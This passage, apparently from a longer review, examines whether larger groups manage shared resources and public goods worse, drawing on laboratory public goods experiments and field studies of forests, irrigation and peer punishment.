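A count of significant results can mislead when the studies are small. If group size made no difference, a study using the usual 5 per cent test would wrongly find that larger groups do worse about one time in forty, and at least two of the seven studies would do so about 1 per cent of the time. If larger groups really do worse but each study has only a 30 per cent chance of detecting it, two out of seven is the most likely result. On these assumptions, finding the effect in two of the seven studies is better evidence for a modest effect than against one. The argument is weaker if journals were more willing to publish studies that found an effect, or if the comparison in the study by Budescu and colleagues,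 a by-product of other work, would not have passed the test by itself.

The experiments above had so few independent groups that they are likely to have missed some effects. Members of a group respond to one another, so each group counts as one observation, however many rounds it plays. With three groups of each size, as in the groundwater experiment, a standard two-sided rank test cannot reach the 5 per cent level even if every small group does better than every large one. With four of each, it can reach that level only if the two sets of results do not overlap at all. Talk could therefore easily have a moderate effect even when four sessions with it and four without show no clear difference.

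The reviewers also sort their studies by whether people harvest more or less. They warn that this is a poor measure when N changes, because selfish users of a fixed pool each take less in a larger group but together overuse it more. If each player takes the same amount from a fixed pool whatever the group size, individual harvests will show no effect, but the total will rise in proportion to the number of players. This happened in the first round of the groundwater experiment, where people in groups of five and ten ordered nearly the same amount each and the larger groups drained the aquifer almost twice as fast. The review's discussion of group size omits that experiment and the market experiments, both of which are evidence that larger groups do worse.

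Another objection is that nearly all these groups have fewer than ten members. How much this matters depends on why larger groups might fail. If the cause is the incentive to overharvest, groups of this size should be enough to show it, since the plain pool with nine users has already lost most of its rent. But if the cause is that people in a crowd cannot watch one another or hold a conversation, the lack of a clear difference between groups of three and eight is little evidence about groups of two hundred, because eight people can do both almost as easily as three.

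The hardest problem is that few of these experiments change only the number of people. In the request games of Budescu and colleagues, a larger group had to divide the same average pool, so the fair share shrank. The Indiana experimenters changed each player's benefit from a token to keep the best earnings equal across group sizes, which left the equilibrium earnings unequal. The groundwater players got twice as many rounds in the smaller groups, and the chimpanzees got an easier task in the larger ones. These choices push the results in different directions, so the average effect could be close to zero even across many more such experiments, and even if group size mattered in every one. In the repeated game of Martinez-Martinez and Normann, which kept the key payoffs the same at every size, cooperation still fell as groups grew.

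## Is it the number of people that matters, or the payoffs that change with it?

In most of the harvesting experiments, larger groups also faced different payoffs, so the results do not show whether group size or payoffs mattered. Public goods experiments have come closer to separating the two, because their payoffs are simpler and some have used groups of up to 100 people. Much of this work tested a claim that the economist Mancur Olson made in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

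### Olson's claim and Chamberlin's reply

Olson wrote that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interest". *Public good provision by large groups* (Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, 2019) sets out his reasons. In a small group, one member may gain enough from the good to provide some of it alone, and members who know each other can put pressure on anyone who shirks. In a large group, nobody notices what one person gives. Olson thought this would discourage even unselfish people, since someone who tried to hold back a flood with a pail would seem "more of a crank than a saint".

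John Chamberlin replied in 1974 that the outcome depends on whether sharing uses the good up. Suppose one more metre of the breakwater that shelters Ines's and Tor's boats is worth 12 crates of fish to each owner at first, and one crate less for every metre already built, while each metre costs 4 crates to build. Selfish owners will pay for more until it is 8 metres long, when another metre is worth only the 4 crates it costs. Ten owners will stop at 8 metres, just as two will, because the extra boats don't reduce the shelter the others get.

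The best length is the one at which another metre is worth 4 crates to all the owners combined. That is 10 metres for two owners and 11.6 for ten. Eight metres gives two owners 96 per cent of the possible gain and ten owners 90 per cent. Olson was right that the larger group falls further short of the best result, but it doesn't end up with less of the good.

Now suppose the owners want a jetty, where two boats cannot use the same metre. Everyone gets an equal share of the space, whoever paid for it. To each owner, the first metre of their own is again worth 12 crates, and each further metre is worth one crate less. An owner who pays for a metre gets half of it if there are two owners, and a third if there are three. Two owners build 8 metres, although 16 would be best. As Olson expected, the larger group does worse. Three owners build nothing, because a third of a metre is worth at most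 4 crates, which only just covers the cost.

### The marginal per-capita return

Most laboratory work uses a simpler good whose value rises in a straight line. Each of N players has z tokens and contributes b_i of them. Player i then earns

z − b_i + α(b_1 + b_2 + … + b_N).

The marginal per-capita return, α, is what each member receives when one member contributes one more token. A player who contributes a token loses 1 − α, so a selfish player gives nothing as long as α is below 1. The group receives Nα tokens for each token contributed, so it gains if Nα is above 1. If everybody contributes everything, each player gains z(Nα − 1) compared with nobody contributing.

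When people join the group, α and Nα cannot both stay the same. With four players and α = 0.4, each contributed token returns 1.6 tokens to the group. If the group grows to 40 and α stays at 0.4, a token returns 16 to the group, and cooperation is worth far more to everyone. If the group's return stays at 1.6 instead, α falls to 0.04, and a contributor loses 0.96 on each token rather than 0.6. The breakwater resembles the first case and the jetty the second.

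Selfish players would contribute nothing in either case, whatever the group size. Any effect of N in these experiments must therefore come from players who care about something besides their own earnings, hope to influence others or misunderstand the game. The game also leaves out two of the advantages Olson saw in small groups, since nobody gains by contributing alone and the players are usually anonymous.

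### When each member's return stays the same

*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) compared groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 students. Each student had 50 tokens a round for ten rounds. Paying so many people in cash would have been expensive, so most played for up to three extra points on their course grade. They logged on from university computers, and each round lasted several days.

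Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, ran a similar game with groups of two to eight in a Nottingham laboratory. They also calculated the averages below for Isaac and colleagues' groups. Weimann and colleagues ran groups of up to 100 in real time by connecting four German laboratories over the internet. A silent video link let participants see that the others were real. Their two projects involved 5,160 students, all playing for cash.

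| Marginal per-capita return | Experiment | Share of tokens contributed, by group size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Weimann and colleagues | 30 people: 10%; 40: 16%; 60: 20%; 100: 23% |
| 0.30 | Isaac and colleagues | 4 people: 18%; 10: 26%; 40: 44%; 100: 40% |
| 0.30 | Nosenzo and colleagues | 4 people: 11%; 8: 23% |
| 0.75 | Isaac and colleagues | 4 people: 43%; 10: 44%; 40: 39%; 100: 38% |
| 0.75 | Nosenzo and colleagues | 2 people: 72%; 3: 55%; 4: 65%; 8: 49% |

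Larger groups mostly contributed more when the return to each member was low, but when it was high, size made no difference in one experiment and reduced contributions in the other. Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016), in *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, found that the positive effect extended beyond students. They had 1,110 members of the general public play online in groups of 10, 40 and 100, with a return of 0.30. Groups ten times as large were 10 per cent more efficient, because contributors gave more.

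A calculation in Ledyard (1993), *Public Goods*, a survey of the early experiments, suggests why size helps when the return is low. Suppose a player values a token that goes to the group β times as much as a token of their own. Contributing a token costs the player 1 − α and raises the group's total by Nα − 1, so it is worthwhile if

β ≥ (1 − α)/(Nα − 1).

With a return of 0.30, β must be at least 3.5 for someone to contribute in a group of four, 0.35 in a group of ten and 0.02 in a group of 100. Almost nobody cares 3.5 times as much about the group's earnings as about their own, but many people may care a fiftieth as much. With a return of 0.75, β needs to be only 0.13 even in a group of four. Mildly generous people will already contribute at that size, so adding members can't raise contributions much.

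This does not explain why larger groups did worse in the Nottingham experiment at a return of 0.75. Groups of every size started out about equally cooperative, contributing between 71 and 77 per cent in the first round. Pairs then kept their contributions steady until the final round, while contributions fell in larger groups, fastest in groups of eight. Nosenzo and colleagues conclude that size has both effects, and that the harmful one shows when payoffs already encourage people to cooperate.

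The grade points in the American experiment are a reason to be cautious about the results from its largest groups. A student's bonus depended on where their earnings fell between the lowest and highest possible, and that range widens as the group grows. Contributing everything in every round instead of nothing lowered a student's bonus by 1.3 grade points in a group of four with a return of 0.30, but by only 0.07 points in a group of 100. Students in large groups may therefore have contributed more because they lost less by doing so. This cannot be the whole explanation, since three groups of 40 that played for cash contributed even more than those playing for points. However, one of those three groups consisted of people from the other two.

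### When the group's return stays the same

Weimann and colleagues tested what they call the Olson hypothesis, that a large group will not provide a good if each member's return is close to zero. Their groups of 100 with a return of 0.04 contributed 23 per cent on average, against 27 per cent in groups of eight with a return of 0.25. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and they concluded that the hypothesis fails.

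In that comparison, however, the public good was more productive for the larger group. A contributed token returned 4 tokens to the group of 100 and only 2 to the group of eight. When the group's return was 2 in both cases, each member of a group of 100 received 0.02 tokens per token contributed, and those groups contributed 13 per cent, half as much as the groups of eight. The same experiments include several more pairs with equal group returns.

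| Group's return on a token | Experiment | Smaller group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Weimann and colleagues | 20 people: 12% | 60 people: 11% |
| 2 | Weimann and colleagues | 8 people: 27% | 100 people: 13% |
| 2.4 | Weimann and colleagues | 40 people: 19% | 60 people: 20% |
| 3 | Isaac and colleagues | 4 people: 43% | 10 people: 26% |
| 3.6 | Weimann and colleagues | 30 people: 26% | 60 people: 26% |
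| 30 | Isaac and colleagues | 40 people: 39% | 100 people: 40% |

Adding people lowered contributions when the smaller group had four or eight members, but not when it had 20 or more. Ledyard's condition fits this quite well. With a group return of 1.2, a member of a group of 20 gets back only 6 per cent of what they contribute, so a fall to 2 per cent in a group of 60 barely changes what they lose by giving. In the last row, each member's return falls from 0.75 to 0.30, but a token that returns 30 to the group is worth giving in either case to anyone with even slight concern for the others. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, had found lower contributions in groups of 10 than in groups of 4, and concluded that larger groups do worse when growth reduces each member's return.

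Weimann and colleagues instead argue that people cooperate when it is obvious that everyone gains from it, and that the gap between the marginal per-capita return and 1/N measures how obvious this is. Groups of 100 with a return of 0.02 and groups of 20 with a return of 0.06 both had a gap of 0.01, and they contributed 13 and 12 per cent respectively. In most of their regressions, the gap and its square predicted contributions better than the alternatives did. The explanation is plausible, but it came from the first set of experiments, and the data do not show what participants found obvious.

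Olson's hypothesis also does better in the final rounds. Contributions fell in every treatment, and by the tenth round they were 3 to 4 per cent in groups of 60 and 100 with a return of 0.02, compared with 13 per cent in the groups of eight. Isaac and colleagues ran a single cash-paid group of 40 with a return of 0.03, and nobody in it contributed anything in the last round. People in large groups are willing to contribute at first, even when their contribution barely benefits any one person, but that willingness seems to wear off.

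### Does a crowd feel powerless?

People in Kerr's 1989 experiments felt more influential in small groups even when they were not. Because this illusion depends on the number of people, it should appear even when payoffs stay constant. Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, studied a related question with 820 Americans who played a public goods game once, online, in groups of 4, 20 or 40. Groups of four had a return of 0.4 per member and 1.6 for the group. Larger groups had either the same return per member or the same return for the group.

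| | 4 people | 20 people | 40 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tokens contributed out of 20, same return per member** | 13.6 | 14.1 | 13.2 |
| **Tokens contributed out of 20, same return for the group** | 13.6 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| **Confidence in the group (1 to 7), same return per member** | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| **Confidence in the group (1 to 7), same return for the group** | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

Participants' confidence that their group could maximise its earnings fell when each member's return fell, but stayed the same when only the number of people changed. Wu and colleagues asked about the group's power, while Kerr asked about the individual's, so both findings can be true. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that people in larger groups are not automatically more pessimistic about what their group can do.

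Only the drop in contributions from groups of 4 to groups of 20, with the group's return held constant, was statistically clear. Groups of 40 contributed more than groups of 20. No theory about size or payoffs would predict this, and it may be due to chance. The stakes were also tiny. Each token was a 0.05 per cent chance of winning two dollars, so a player who contributed all 20 tokens risked at most 2 cents on average. In a second experiment, with the group's return held constant, Wu and colleagues let participants punish others or choose partners by reputation. Both raised cooperation at all three group sizes.

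### Changing only the number of people

Some payoffs let an experimenter hold both the cost of giving and the gain from joint cooperation constant while changing group size. In *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, Barcelo and Capraro (2015) used an N-person Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player has 10 cents to keep or give up. Giving them up produces 30 cents, which the other players share equally. In a group of two, the partner receives all 30 cents, and in a group of eleven, each of the ten others receives 3. At any group size, the giver loses 10 cents, and each player earns 30 cents if all give and 10 if none do.

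Players made this choice once, and 41 per cent gave up the money in groups of two, compared with 26 per cent in groups of eleven. Barcelo and Capraro also ran a public goods game with groups of 4 and 40, in which every cent contributed returned half a cent to each member. The average contribution was 3.9 cents out of 10 in the groups of 4 and 6.9 cents in the groups of 40, and the share of people who gave nothing fell from 48 to 21 per cent. If everyone contributed everything, each player would earn 20 cents in a group of 4 and two dollars in a group of 40.

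Barcelo and Capraro conclude that the "pure" effect of group size is negative, and that the effect turns positive only when growth makes cooperation more rewarding or reduces what people give up to cooperate. Isaac and colleagues use "pure numbers effect" for what happens when each member's return stays fixed. The two teams agree on how people behave but define unchanged payoffs differently. Barcelo and Capraro's usage is more helpful for a shared resource, since a new fisher does not make the bay produce more.

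People may give less often in the groups of eleven because a large group spreads the harm of keeping the money more thinly. Keeping it costs one person 30 cents in a pair, but costs ten people 3 cents each in a group of eleven. If everybody else gives, the keeper ends up 40 cents ahead of the partner in a pair but only 13 cents ahead of each of the others in a group of eleven, so people who dislike being far ahead have less reason to give in the larger group. Doubt about whether the others will give cannot explain the difference, at least for a selfish player, because keeping the money earns 10 cents more whatever the others do, and nobody can retaliate in a game played once.

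Barcelo and Capraro show that a standard model of people who dislike inequality predicts less cooperation in a larger Prisoner's Dilemma but no effect of group size in the public goods game. A model of people who care about the group's total payoff predicts an effect only in the public goods game, so explaining both results takes both motives. Their own model, which has no adjustable parameters, predicts the direction of both effects correctly but is far off on the amount of cooperation. For example, it predicts that nobody will cooperate in groups of eleven.

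The experiment had about 75 people in each condition, and the difference was only just significant. It also compared pairs with a larger group, and pairs may be a special case. Barcelo and Capraro cite a repeated game in which pairs cooperated more than groups of three, but groups of three cooperated about as much as groups of four or five. But in Martinez-Martinez and Normann's repeated game, cooperation kept falling as group size increased to nine.

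### Benefits that level off

Many public goods become more valuable as more people contribute, but only up to a point. In Capraro and Barcelo (2015), *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, cooperating cost 10 cents. Each of the first ten cooperators earned everybody in the group 5 cents, and any others added nothing. The experiment used 12 group sizes between 3 and 100, and each of the 1,195 participants chose once.

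Cooperation rose by about 1.9 percentage points per extra person up to groups of 15, then fell by about 0.2 points per person. Capraro and Barcelo interpret this as a peak in medium-sized groups, like the one several field studies have found. But they fitted one line on each side of the size where cooperation happened to be highest, which makes a peak look more certain than it is. When they fitted a single curve to all the data, they found no significant effect of group size.

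The share of cooperators is also a poor measure of success in this game. A group of 100 in which 15 per cent cooperate gets the full benefit of the good, while a group of 15 in which half cooperate does not. Since the group does best with exactly ten cooperators, the rate of cooperation should fall as groups grow beyond ten.

Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019), in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, looked for the peak again but found that cooperation rose with group size, with no sign of a turning point. They had the same Spanish volunteers play in groups of different sizes, one round every two weeks, and told them nothing about the results until the end. Benefits levelled off at 10 cooperators for half of the volunteers and at 20 for the other half, which made no difference to cooperation. They estimated that the odds of a person cooperating were about 1.8 times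 as high in a group of 40 as in a group of five. Roughly half the volunteers never cooperated and slightly under a tenth always did, so the effect came from the minority who cooperated in some rounds and not in others.

The order of the rounds weakens this result. Everyone began in groups of 40 and ended in groups of five, so the data would look the same if people had simply become less generous over the four months. Only 107 of the 200 volunteers completed all the rounds, although those who dropped out had cooperated about as much as those who stayed.

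Some theory suggests that cooperation peaks at an intermediate group size. Wang and Zudenkova (2014) model a repeated public goods game in which members sometimes cannot contribute. In their model, adding members strengthens cooperation in small groups but weakens it in large ones.

A shared resource requires more people to hold back as the group grows, whereas a good that needs ten volunteers needs ten in a group of any size. If a pasture can feed ten cows and each household owns one, two households must keep theirs at home when there are twelve households, and ninety must when there are a hundred.

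### Which results apply to a shared pool?

A commons and a public good are the same game when everybody suffers equally from each person's use. Suppose a day at sea earns a boat's owner 10 crates, but the engine fouls the harbour and every owner loses 4 crates of shellfish, however much they fish themselves. An owner who stays in port gives up 10 crates and saves every owner, including themselves, 4 crates. Staying in port is therefore a contribution to a linear public good with a marginal per-capita return of 0.4. A newcomer benefits from the cleaner water without reducing anyone else's benefit, so as the group grows, the return to each member stays the same and the group's return rises. The results above in which larger groups contribute more would apply to this harbour.

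In a fishing ground or an aquifer, the harm one user does to another depends on how much the other harvests, because common-pool resources, unlike public goods, are rival (subtractable). In the running example, the average return falls by 0.25 for every token in the pool. If the group has 48 tokens in the pool, divided equally among its members, a user who withdraws a small amount of effort gives up rent at a rate of 6 per token and raises the total return on everyone's remaining tokens at a rate of 12. The group therefore gains 2 for each unit of rent the user gives up, whether it has eight members or a hundred, and each of the N members gets 2/N.

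| Total harvest | Rent a user gives up per token held back | Gain to all tokens in the pool | Group's return | Return per member, 8 users | Return per member, 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 48 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 8 | 10 | 1.25 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 36 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

At 48 tokens, the returns per member are the same as in the experiments by Weimann and colleagues in which groups of eight contributed 27 per cent and groups of 100 contributed 13 per cent. These results, and others from public goods experiments that hold the group's return constant, are the ones to apply to a fixed pool. They suggest that restraint falls as a group grows from a handful of users to a few dozen, and that further growth matters much less, as long as the total harvest is the same.

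Even if the pool grows in proportion to the group, each member still gets one Nth of the group's return, which then depends on the harvest per person. The experiments that hold the return per member constant as people join therefore do not represent either a fixed pool or one that grows with the group. They do apply to things a fishing community shares without using up, such as the breakwater, storm warnings or a survey of the stock. A large village may find it easier than a small one to pay for these and still overfish more.

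Even the appropriate public goods results probably make restraint look easier than it is in a pool. Giving up a token always costs the same in the linear game, but in the pool the cost rises as the group cuts back. The table shows it going from 2 to 9 between the selfish equilibrium for eight users and the optimum, while the group's return falls from 8 to 1. The last steps cost each user nearly as much as they bring in for everybody.

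Users who show more restraint in a shared pool also benefit less from the restraint of others. A user with 20 tokens in the pool gains 5 each time somebody else holds one back, while a user with 4 tokens gains 1. In a linear public goods game, everyone gets the same amount from each contribution, including those who give nothing. People who cooperate only while they feel fairly treated may therefore give up sooner in a pool.

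People may behave differently in giving and taking games even when the payoffs match exactly. In Brewer and Kramer's experiment, group size affected how much people gave but not how much they took. If harvesters generally respond this way, the fall in contributions from groups of eight to groups of 100 may overstate how much each fisher's restraint weakens as a village grows.

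## Do larger communities manage real forests, fisheries and water worse?

Unlike groups in an experiment, whose size and rules are set by the experimenter, real communities write their own rules and change them when they fail, and the number of users depends on things that also affect the resource. A village may have 400 households instead of 40 because it has more forest or lies on a road. The road also brings buyers from the town, so if the woods around the larger village are thinner, the cause may be the price of timber and not the number of people cutting it. A larger village may also be richer and able to pay for things a poor one can't.

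Laboratory researchers avoid these problems by assigning people to groups at random. Kopelman and colleagues point out that field researchers generally can't control a setting this way, although they also cite a comparison across several areas of research that found effects of similar size in laboratory and field studies. But only field studies can observe groups of several hundred households that have shared a resource for generations, and users in the field can pay somebody to enforce the rules, which most laboratory groups cannot do.

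### Paying for a guard

Villagers in Kumaon, in the Indian Himalaya, elect councils to look after their forests. A council can hire a guard to stop people from taking more wood and fodder than its rules allow. Arun Agrawal and Sanjeev Goyal modeled this choice in *Group Size and Collective Action* (2001), assuming that a village can't usefully hire a fraction of a guard and that a council can't fully shut out households that don't contribute. In the model, small villages struggle to pay for a guard and large ones struggle with households that don't pay, so medium-sized villages should do best.

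As a simplified example, suppose a guard costs 6,000 rupees a year and can watch the woods of up to 100 households, and a protected forest is worth 300 rupees a year to each household. The council also has to chase people for their dues, which is harder in larger villages because neighbours know each other less well. Suppose this costs each household one rupee a year for every household in the village.

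| Households | Guards | Wages per household | Chasing dues, per household | Total per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 600 | 10 | 610 |
| 22 | 1 | 273 | 22 | 295 |
| 50 | 1 | 120 | 50 | 170 |
| 100 | 1 | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| 101 | 2 | 119 | 101 | 220 |
| 200 | 2 | 60 | 200 | 260 |
| 300 | 3 | 60 | 300 | 360 |

Villages of 22 to 217 households can protect their forest for less than the 300 rupees that protection is worth to each household. Smaller villages would also gain from protection, but not enough to pay a guard's full wage. Beyond 100 households, wages per household stop falling because more people need more guards, while the cost of collecting dues keeps growing. Two villages of 15 households each could reach the minimum size by sharing a guard, so this disadvantage of small groups is easier to fix than that of large ones.

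The example assumes that a larger village has a larger forest. If the resource stays the same size, medium-sized groups can have an advantage even if collecting dues costs nothing. In the running example, a guard who held the total harvest at the optimum would add 36 to the rent of two users, 196 to that of eight and 311 to that of a hundred. Two users gain little because they overharvest only slightly, while a hundred gain much more in total but only about 3 each. If the guard costs 100, groups of two or three are better off without one. The gain per user after paying the wage is largest, at 12, in a group of eight.

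The guard thus costs each person less as the group grows, but each person also has less reason to pay. With a hundred users, each owes 1. Suppose that when one user doesn't pay, the guard works 1 per cent less and the pool loses 1 per cent of the gain from protection, or 3.1. That user bears a hundredth of the loss, about 0.03, and so comes out ahead by keeping the 1. By the same arithmetic, a selfish user in a group of N pays only if protection is worth at least N times what it costs.

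A cost that must be met in full can help here. If the guard will not work for less than the full wage, any user who refuses to pay loses the whole benefit of protection, 3.1, to save 1. Everyone should therefore pay if they trust the others to. As with other agreements that need everybody, that trust is harder to sustain in a large village, which probably has to make the dues compulsory. That requires an authority people already obey.

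Agrawal and Goyal compared forest councils in Kumaon and found, as their model predicts, that medium-sized villages were the most likely to provide for monitoring. The smallest often could not raise the resources for it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes*, object that work of this kind plotted collective action against group size without controlling for other differences between villages. If medium-sized villages in Kumaon were also better off, or further from a timber market, the same curve would appear.

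### Forest patrols in a panda reserve

Yang and colleagues found a better test in the Wolong Nature Reserve in Sichuan, China, where some 1,200 households live. In 2001 the reserve began paying households to watch the forest for illegal logging. Officials first considered giving each household its own parcel, but so many small boundaries would have been too hard to define and too costly to manage. Instead, they drew the boundaries along rivers, ridges and valleys and assigned each parcel to a group of 1 to 16 households. The households could not choose their parcel or their partners.

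Each group decided for itself how often to patrol and whether to take turns. If officials found illegal logging in a group's parcel, they cut the pay of every household in the group, unless the group had reported the culprits. Each household therefore had an incentive to take the money and leave the patrolling to the others.

Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to a random sample of 156 households and estimated that households did the most monitoring, 9.2 working days a year each, in groups of eight or nine. They also compared satellite maps of 151 parcels from 2001 and 2007. Forest cover grew most in parcels with nine households, by 15.8 percentage points. By their coefficients, the gain was 6 or 7 points smaller for a single household and about 5 points smaller for a group of 16, so groups of every size gained forest.

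The officials gave larger groups larger parcels to keep the area per household roughly the same. Wolong is thus a case of the growing pool, and effort per household is a fair measure of effort per hectare, which it would not be in a forest of fixed size. They also gave larger groups more distant parcels, with slightly higher pay. The working days include travel, so distance should have raised the recorded effort of large groups. The actual drop in effort beyond nine households is therefore, if anything, larger than the recorded drop.

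The evidence for the curve is firmer for effort than for forest cover. The coefficient that bends the curve is about three times its standard error for effort but only a little over twice for forest cover, and the maps were correct at 80 to 88 per cent of the checked points. Yang and colleagues also left out one parcel that lost its forest to tourist development. This was sensible, but nine households watched that parcel, so keeping it would have lowered the curve at its peak. The curve remained when they dropped either the single-household parcels or the two parcels with 15 and 16 households.

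Yang and colleagues attribute the peak to two opposing effects of group size. Households in larger groups were more likely to do no monitoring, but larger groups were also more likely to punish members who did none, by docking their pay or telling them off, and punishment reduced free riding. Someone who shirks in a large group falls out with more neighbours, which may be why enforcement was stronger in larger groups.

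Both forces appear in data from 113 households, but together they don't produce a peak. Each added household directly raises free riding by 0.146 on the model's scale. It also strengthens enforcement, which lowers free riding by about 0.054 (0.103 times 0.522). On balance, free riding rises with every added household, from the second to the sixteenth. A peak would require enforcement to outweigh free riding in small groups but not in large ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that this happens, but a linear model cannot show it. The simplest alternative explanation is that a very small group has too few people to send out, which is the old argument about lumps.

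Wolong also has help that most villages lack. The reserve pays the monitors, inspects their work, rewards informers and runs timber checkpoints at both ends of the only main road. At local wages, the highest payment would have bought roughly 20 days of work, but even in the best groups households worked less than half of that. Social standing mattered as much as group size, since households with close ties to local leaders put in 54 per cent less effort than others. Yang and colleagues believe, from long fieldwork in the reserve, that loggers kept away from those households' parcels.

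### When the rules stand between size and the forest

Yang and colleagues list earlier studies that disagree about the effect of group size. On forests, they cite Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre (2006) as evidence that larger groups do better in the Indian Himalaya, while Ambika Gautam (2007) found no significant effect in Nepal. They also list Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld (2010), who studied 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia, as finding no effect. The Ethiopian study used an experimental game to measure the share of members who cooperate when others do. Groups with a larger share had healthier forests, and patrolling was one of the main ways those members enforced cooperation.

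Amy Poteete and Elinor Ostrom explained some of this disagreement in *Heterogeneity, Group Size and Collective Action* (2004), drawing on a research network that uses common methods to study forests and their users in several countries. They argued that researchers define group size differently, that its effect is nonlinear, and that institutions influence how the number of users affects the forest. A village of 300 households with elected officers, written rules and a paid guard may do better than a village of 30 with none of these, and the larger village's size may have helped it establish them.

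This makes the effect of size hard to define, let alone estimate. If a researcher compares only large and small villages that have a guard, the comparison leaves out how size affects a village's chance of getting one, which may be its main effect. If the researcher ignores guards, the result combines the benefit of being able to hire one with the harm of having more woodcutters. Both estimates can be correct even if they have opposite signs.

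*Determinants and impact of local institutions for common resource management* examines which villages act collectively and, separately, how their institutions affect the forest. More populous villages were more likely to act collectively, while villages with earlier experience of local management institutions were, surprisingly, less likely to. The statistical method used to estimate the effect on the forest was meant to allow for the possibility that the state of the forest had shaped the institutions. Local management helped, but apparently not enough to safeguard the forests and commons. Large landowners did much of the damage, especially where the products would sell well.

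### Water

In the villages Robert Wade studied in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, the only organizations that managed irrigation water covered a whole village, not just the farmers who shared a canal outlet, according to FAO's *The twin issues of group size and homogeneity*. The same organization also managed grazing, so it could spread its running costs over two resources, and it could rely on ties and authority that already existed. Wade concluded that the best size for a group depends more on these social factors than on the boundaries of the water system.

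Wade's villages suggest a limit to what commons games can show. In those games every added user puts more pressure on the pool, but in the villages many of the people who supported the organization did not compete for the water from any given outlet. They contributed money and authority without adding to the demand for that water.

Larger irrigation groups can also do worse. Masako Fujiie, Yujiro Hayami and Masao Kikuchi (2005) surveyed irrigators' associations in the Philippines and found that members had more difficulty organizing canal upkeep when the association was large. It was also harder where water was plentiful everywhere, where the population was sparser, where many households did not farm and where irrigation was recent. Several of these conditions would make it easier to ignore one's neighbours, and a large association whose members have little else in common lacks what held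 Wade's villages together.

### Punishing each other

If a community has no guard, its members have to enforce the rules themselves. This raises the same problem as paying the guard, because whoever confronts a free rider has the trouble of doing it, while everyone shares the benefit. David Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand could not, since each would look for an excuse to leave the trouble to the others.

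*Punishing free-riders* (Carpenter, 2006) tested whether punishment fails in larger groups. 735 students played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of 5 or 10, and the members of each group changed after every round. Each player had 20 francs of laboratory money a round, and every franc contributed returned either 0.375 or 0.75 francs to each group member. After seeing what the others had given, players could pay to assign them penalty points, each of which cut the target's earnings for that round by a tenth. One point cost 1 franc and ten cost 30. Some players could punish everyone in the group, some only half of the others, some only one person and some nobody.

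Groups of ten contributed no less than groups of five. When players could punish all or half of the others, groups of ten were contributing nearly the full amount by the last round, while groups of five stayed roughly where they started. When each player could punish only one other person, contributions were no higher than without punishment.

People punished less in the larger groups. Carpenter estimates that members of groups of ten each spent about 2.5 francs less per round on punishment than members of groups of five, when the average over all players was 2.8 francs. He compares this to bystanders being slower to help a stranger when others could. He thinks the larger number of punishers more than makes up for the lower spending. That does not fit all his results, because free riders in groups of ten also received fewer punishment points than equally selfish players in groups of five.

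Another explanation is the design. Marco Casari pointed out in 2005 that, for the same price, a point reduced the target's earnings more in the larger groups. Each point took away a share of those earnings, and a free rider earns more when nine people contribute than when four do. The table shows how much one point took from a player who gave nothing while everybody else gave everything.

| Group size | Return per member | Group's return on a franc | Francs lost per point |
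|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.375 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.375 | 3.75 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 15.5 |

At the same return per member, a point cost its target almost twice as much in a group of ten as in a group of five. The two middle rows give a fairer comparison, since a point cost the target nearly the same in both. The group's return is also the same in both, as it is in a shared pool when people join and the total harvest doesn't change. In Carpenter's estimates, groups of ten still contributed clearly more than groups of five when players could punish everyone or half of the others. Without punishment, the difference was small. So punishment seems to work at least as well among ten people as among five.

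Whether peer punishment would work among 200 people depends on why punishment by one person failed. Carpenter concludes that players must be able to watch at least half of their group. But in a group of five, half of the others is two people, so the results fit equally well with a rule that everyone needs at least two or three people watching them. In a village of 200, Carpenter's rule would require about a hundred watchers for each person, while the second rule would require only a few neighbours.

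Free riders' reactions give some support to the second reading. For each punishment point they received, they raised their next contribution by about 0.3 francs when the whole group could punish them and 0.6 when half of it could, but by only 0.1 when a single person could. People seem to give way to several critics but resent criticism from just one. Punishment also had a drawback that might be greater in larger groups. Players who gave more than average and were punished anyway gave less afterwards, except when only one person could punish them.

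In a related model of team production, Carpenter and his co-authors argue that mutual monitoring can work in large groups if enough members will punish shirkers at their own expense. Everyone in these games sees exactly what the people they monitor have done. Fishers who land their catch on the same beach can see nearly as well what the others have taken. Farmers who pump from private wells can't see how much their neighbors use, so their village has to pay for meters or inspectors, which raises the same problem as paying for a guard.

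### What the surveys miss

The studies above measure good management differently. Agrawal and Goyal looked at whether a community provided for monitoring, Fujiie and colleagues at whether farmers maintained their canals, and the village study at both collective action and the state of the forest. Yang and colleagues measured both effort and trees in the same place and found that the two peaked at nearly the same group size. Effort and forest condition may not match elsewhere, because a large community can patrol more and still have thinner woods if it also has more people who might overharvest.

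The communities studied may also be unrepresentative. Agrawal, in *Common Resources and Institutional Sustainability*, notes that the case for common property rests chiefly on hundreds of studies of commons that succeeded. More recent research has not moved much towards field studies, at least where it measures whether individuals cooperate. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* (2025) reviews 135 papers, of which 102 are experiments and 16 are correlational studies. Group size is not among the nine factors it identifies.

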